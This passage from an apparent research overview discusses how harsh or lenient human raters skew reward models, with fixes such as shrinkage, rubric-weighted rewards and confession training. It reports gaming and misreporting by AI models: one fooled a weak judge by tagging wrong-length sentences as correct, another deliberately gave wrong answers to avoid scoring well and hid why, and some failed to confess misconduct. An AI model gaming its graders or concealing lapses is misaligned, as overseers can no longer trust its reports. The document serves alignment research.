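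The new ranking is uncertain because the researchers fitted the formula separately for each system, and scores from separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point. They did this because a joint version didn't work, and they present the results as a proof of concept. The method also needs different raters to score overlapping sets of answers. If one rater scores only the refund agent and another scores only human clerks, the data can't show whether the agent's low scores come from a harsh rater or a bad agent.

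Severity in this model isn't the same as λ, however, because a high ρ lowers all of a rater's scores, not only those for answers with lapses. To find λ, the developer has to estimate how much each rater's choices change when one of the answers contains a lapse.

Such estimates are very rough when each rater makes only a few choices. Even with closely matched answers that differ by one unit of lapse, the standard error of a rater's λ is at least 2 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is at least 0.5 after 16 comparisons and at least 0.2 after 100.

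A common remedy is to pull each rater's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data on that rater. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used this to correct for how 1,394 people used a scale from 0 to 100. This reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.58 percent, from about 25.5 to 23.3 points. The method needed five ratings per person to predict better than a single correction for everyone, and it did worse than the single correction with about three.

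The correction left the reward model's choices between answers unchanged. It can stretch or shift a rater's scores but not reverse their order, so it can't stop a reward model from ranking a bland reply above a helpful one with a harmless lie. A separate λ could prevent that ranking because it changes how much the lie counts relative to quality. The developer would estimate each rater's λ, then train the reward model as if every rater had used the value in the guidelines.

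The correction may work worst for the people it is meant for. Raj's method made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of raters, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities when extreme views matter. If the average λ is 1.6 and the estimate from a rater's own choices is 3, an even blend of the two gives 2.3, so the developer underestimates how punitive that rater is. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. The methods did worse for people who disagreed with others. People who had supplied fewer ratings were not significantly harder to predict, so collecting more ratings from a dissenting rater may not solve the problem.

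Using one λ per person is also a simplification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the same person can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that a rater's severity doesn't depend on what they scored earlier. For example, a rater might be very strict about lies and relaxed about rudeness, but become stricter about both after an hour of reading abuse.

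### Separate scores, written rubrics and caps

If raters score quality and harm separately, developers can choose how much weight to give harm without estimating λ. Following earlier work by Dai and colleagues, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. Meta likewise used a separate reward model for safety.

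An angry rater can still lower the quality score. If the lying reply gets a 3 for quality when the same reply without the lie gets a 6, the quality score already includes a penalty for the lie, and the developer will then deduct for harm as well. But raters sometimes judge different qualities separately. In Ali and colleagues' data, people also rated as toxic about a fifth of the responses they considered emotionally aware. Scoring the same reply with and without the lie would show how much the lie lowers the quality score.

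A written rubric defines what each score means. OpenAI's rubric for the accuracy of summaries, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint, allows at most 5 out of 7 if a summary adds anything to the original article, however small, and a 4 if the addition is substantial. A trivial invention therefore loses at least two points and a serious one about three, which is hard to justify by the harm done. The rubric also left room for disagreement, since two people rating the same summary for accuracy gave scores more than one point apart in 22.6 percent of cases.

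Developers can also cap the penalty. For example, they might deduct at most 1.5 points for a harmless lie, however angry the rater is. But a cap reduces all larger penalties to the same value, so different kinds of lapse need different caps.

### A reward made of visible weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model whose penalties a developer can read and change. They started with Claude's constitution, a public document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and used an AI model to turn it into 329 rubric items, each covering a single behaviour, such as overstating certainty. Separate items cover feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, so the developer can penalise either without rewarding the other.

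The researchers used the 89 items that varied enough in their tests or that they wanted to adjust. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) scored possible answers on each item and ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores:

r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₈₉s₈₉

Each s is the score on one item, and each β is the weight that best reproduces the rankings. The researchers then changed some weights by hand, selected the answer with the highest reward for each prompt, and trained the models on the selected answers. When they increased the weight on helpfulness for risky requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful, so the method lets researchers adjust this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

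To test sycophancy, researchers asked a model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A model with its own opinion should give the same rating both times. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, and the researchers kept a third kind of text, arguments, for a later test.

The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt and got a fresh answer to compare with the original, because one answer alone isn't enough to tell whether praise is sincere. If the original rating was closer than the fresh one to what the user wanted to hear, the original answer counted as sycophantic. A second item, "performative independence", covered ratings that moved the other way. The researchers penalised both so that a model couldn't escape the penalty by contradicting every user.

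Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured sycophantic answers even though Gemma had ranked them using a constitution that discourages flattery. This mistake could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model. Qwen's weight was close to zero, and GPT-OSS's was negative. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models, including on arguments, which they hadn't seen in training. With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison, but it didn't disappear, partly because the grader made mistakes.

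Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which good behaviour can't have a negative weight and bad behaviour can't have a positive one. This would have prevented Gemma's mistake but not over-penalising, because a weight of −10 on lying has the right sign. Preventing over-penalising also requires a limit on the size of the weight.

In another test, the researchers changed preference data so that it increasingly favoured stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, but the rubric-based ones mostly didn't. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender but none for which gender benefits, so it could hardly represent a preference for the stereotype. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the ordinary models learned from 400 job comparisons, all open to the added bias, while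 the rubric-based ones learned from 200 of them and unaltered rankings on other subjects.

The protection probably wouldn't extend to punitive raters. If they penalised lying too heavily, the fitted weight on the rubric's item for lying would be too large. But the developer could see that weight and change it, for example from the −1.54 implied by raters' choices to the −1 specified in the guidelines. Nobody has yet tried this with human raters' penalties; the rankings in the experiment came from AI models. The experiment also selected answers from fixed lists, so it doesn't show whether a model under stronger training would find behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover.

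### Rewarding a model for admitting a lapse

A lower λ doesn't remove the incentive to hide a lapse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove part of it. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't change the reward for the answer, so an agent that lied about the refund loses no further reward by reporting the lie. It also has no reason to lie just to have something to confess, because an honest report of a clean answer earns the confession reward too.

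OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have left 22 percent of its misconduct unreported. OpenAI says most of the missed cases came from real confusion about the instructions.

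The best evidence comes from an experiment with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

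Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest confession can get more reward than a false denial because an admission is easy to check. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task passes 10 percent of the time and a trick passes 50 percent, so the model gets more reward by using the trick. If the judge also accepts a false denial half the time, an honest confession gets more reward once the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is likely when the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

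A LessWrong comment, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, gives a reason to doubt that this will last. When a model reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer, so a capable model could learn which false reports succeed. The weak-judge experiment doesn't answer this objection, because its reports could be checked by counting the words in a sentence. Barak and colleagues also found one test where confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well, and it usually admitted giving them but not why.

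*Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that teaching honesty to the same weights that do the work could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. It proposes a separate add-on that stays off while the model writes its answer.

Confessions can't correct an excessive penalty for the answer itself. An agent that confesses still keeps whatever it gained by hiding a lie from the rater. The customer who receives the lie doesn't see the confession, but the shop does and could use it to find bad replies. If the developer then deducted points for what the model confessed, however, the model would again be penalised for admitting a lapse.

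### Do severe raters deserve less weight?

Correcting for harsh raters assumes that they are wrong. The punitive 30 percent in the earlier example may be overreacting, or the majority may have grown used to machines that lie. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) criticises methods that filter out workers with "strong opinions", and objects that a single training signal does not show who held which view.

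Severity can also differ between groups. Ali and colleagues had all their participants judge responses to prompts about gender, and men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. A developer who gave severe raters less weight would therefore unintentionally give women less weight on average. This doesn't mean that most severe raters represent a group's view. In Raj's data, gender explained less than 2 percent of the differences in people's baseline scores, and none of the other five traits tested had a reliable effect. But a severe rater's moral view can deserve consideration even if nobody else shares it.

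One argument for discounting some raters is that a single bad rater can distort an average. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), the researchers added a rater that answered at random to a group of four language models, and the group's average was closest to the random answers. This justifies discounting people who answer carelessly, but not people who are consistently severe. There is also no obvious cutoff, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency varied gradually, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

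Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on the majority's choice, so ignoring the minority's ratings can make a considerable difference. The result doesn't show that the minority's penalty was right, because an excessive penalty would also reduce toxicity.

Developers can partly answer the objection by publishing the baseline. If the published penalty for a harmless lie is one point, a rater who thinks it should be three can challenge it, which they can't do if the developer reduces the weight of their ratings without telling them. Discounting is also easier to defend when raters depart from rules they agreed to apply. If the guidelines don't specify a penalty, a severe score is a legitimate answer to the question the developer asked.

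Developers can also keep the disagreement between raters visible by storing every score with some information about who gave it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends this partly because it lets developers reweight their raters afterwards to match the population. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts raters into groups that share a view of how severe racism is, and gives each text a separate score for each group. The shop's developer could similarly train one reward model with a λ of 1 and another with a λ of 3, and have people look at the replies that the two models score differently. This would show where the choice of λ matters, though it wouldn't settle which reply the agent should give.

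For grave harms, the developer can replace the vote with a rule. If instructions for a weapon always get the lowest reward, neither discounting severe raters nor a lenient majority can weaken that protection. The correction then affects only smaller lapses, such as the claim about the manager, where a mistake in either direction does limited damage. But if only the developer's staff decide what counts as grave, the rule can leave out the same people's views as the vote did.
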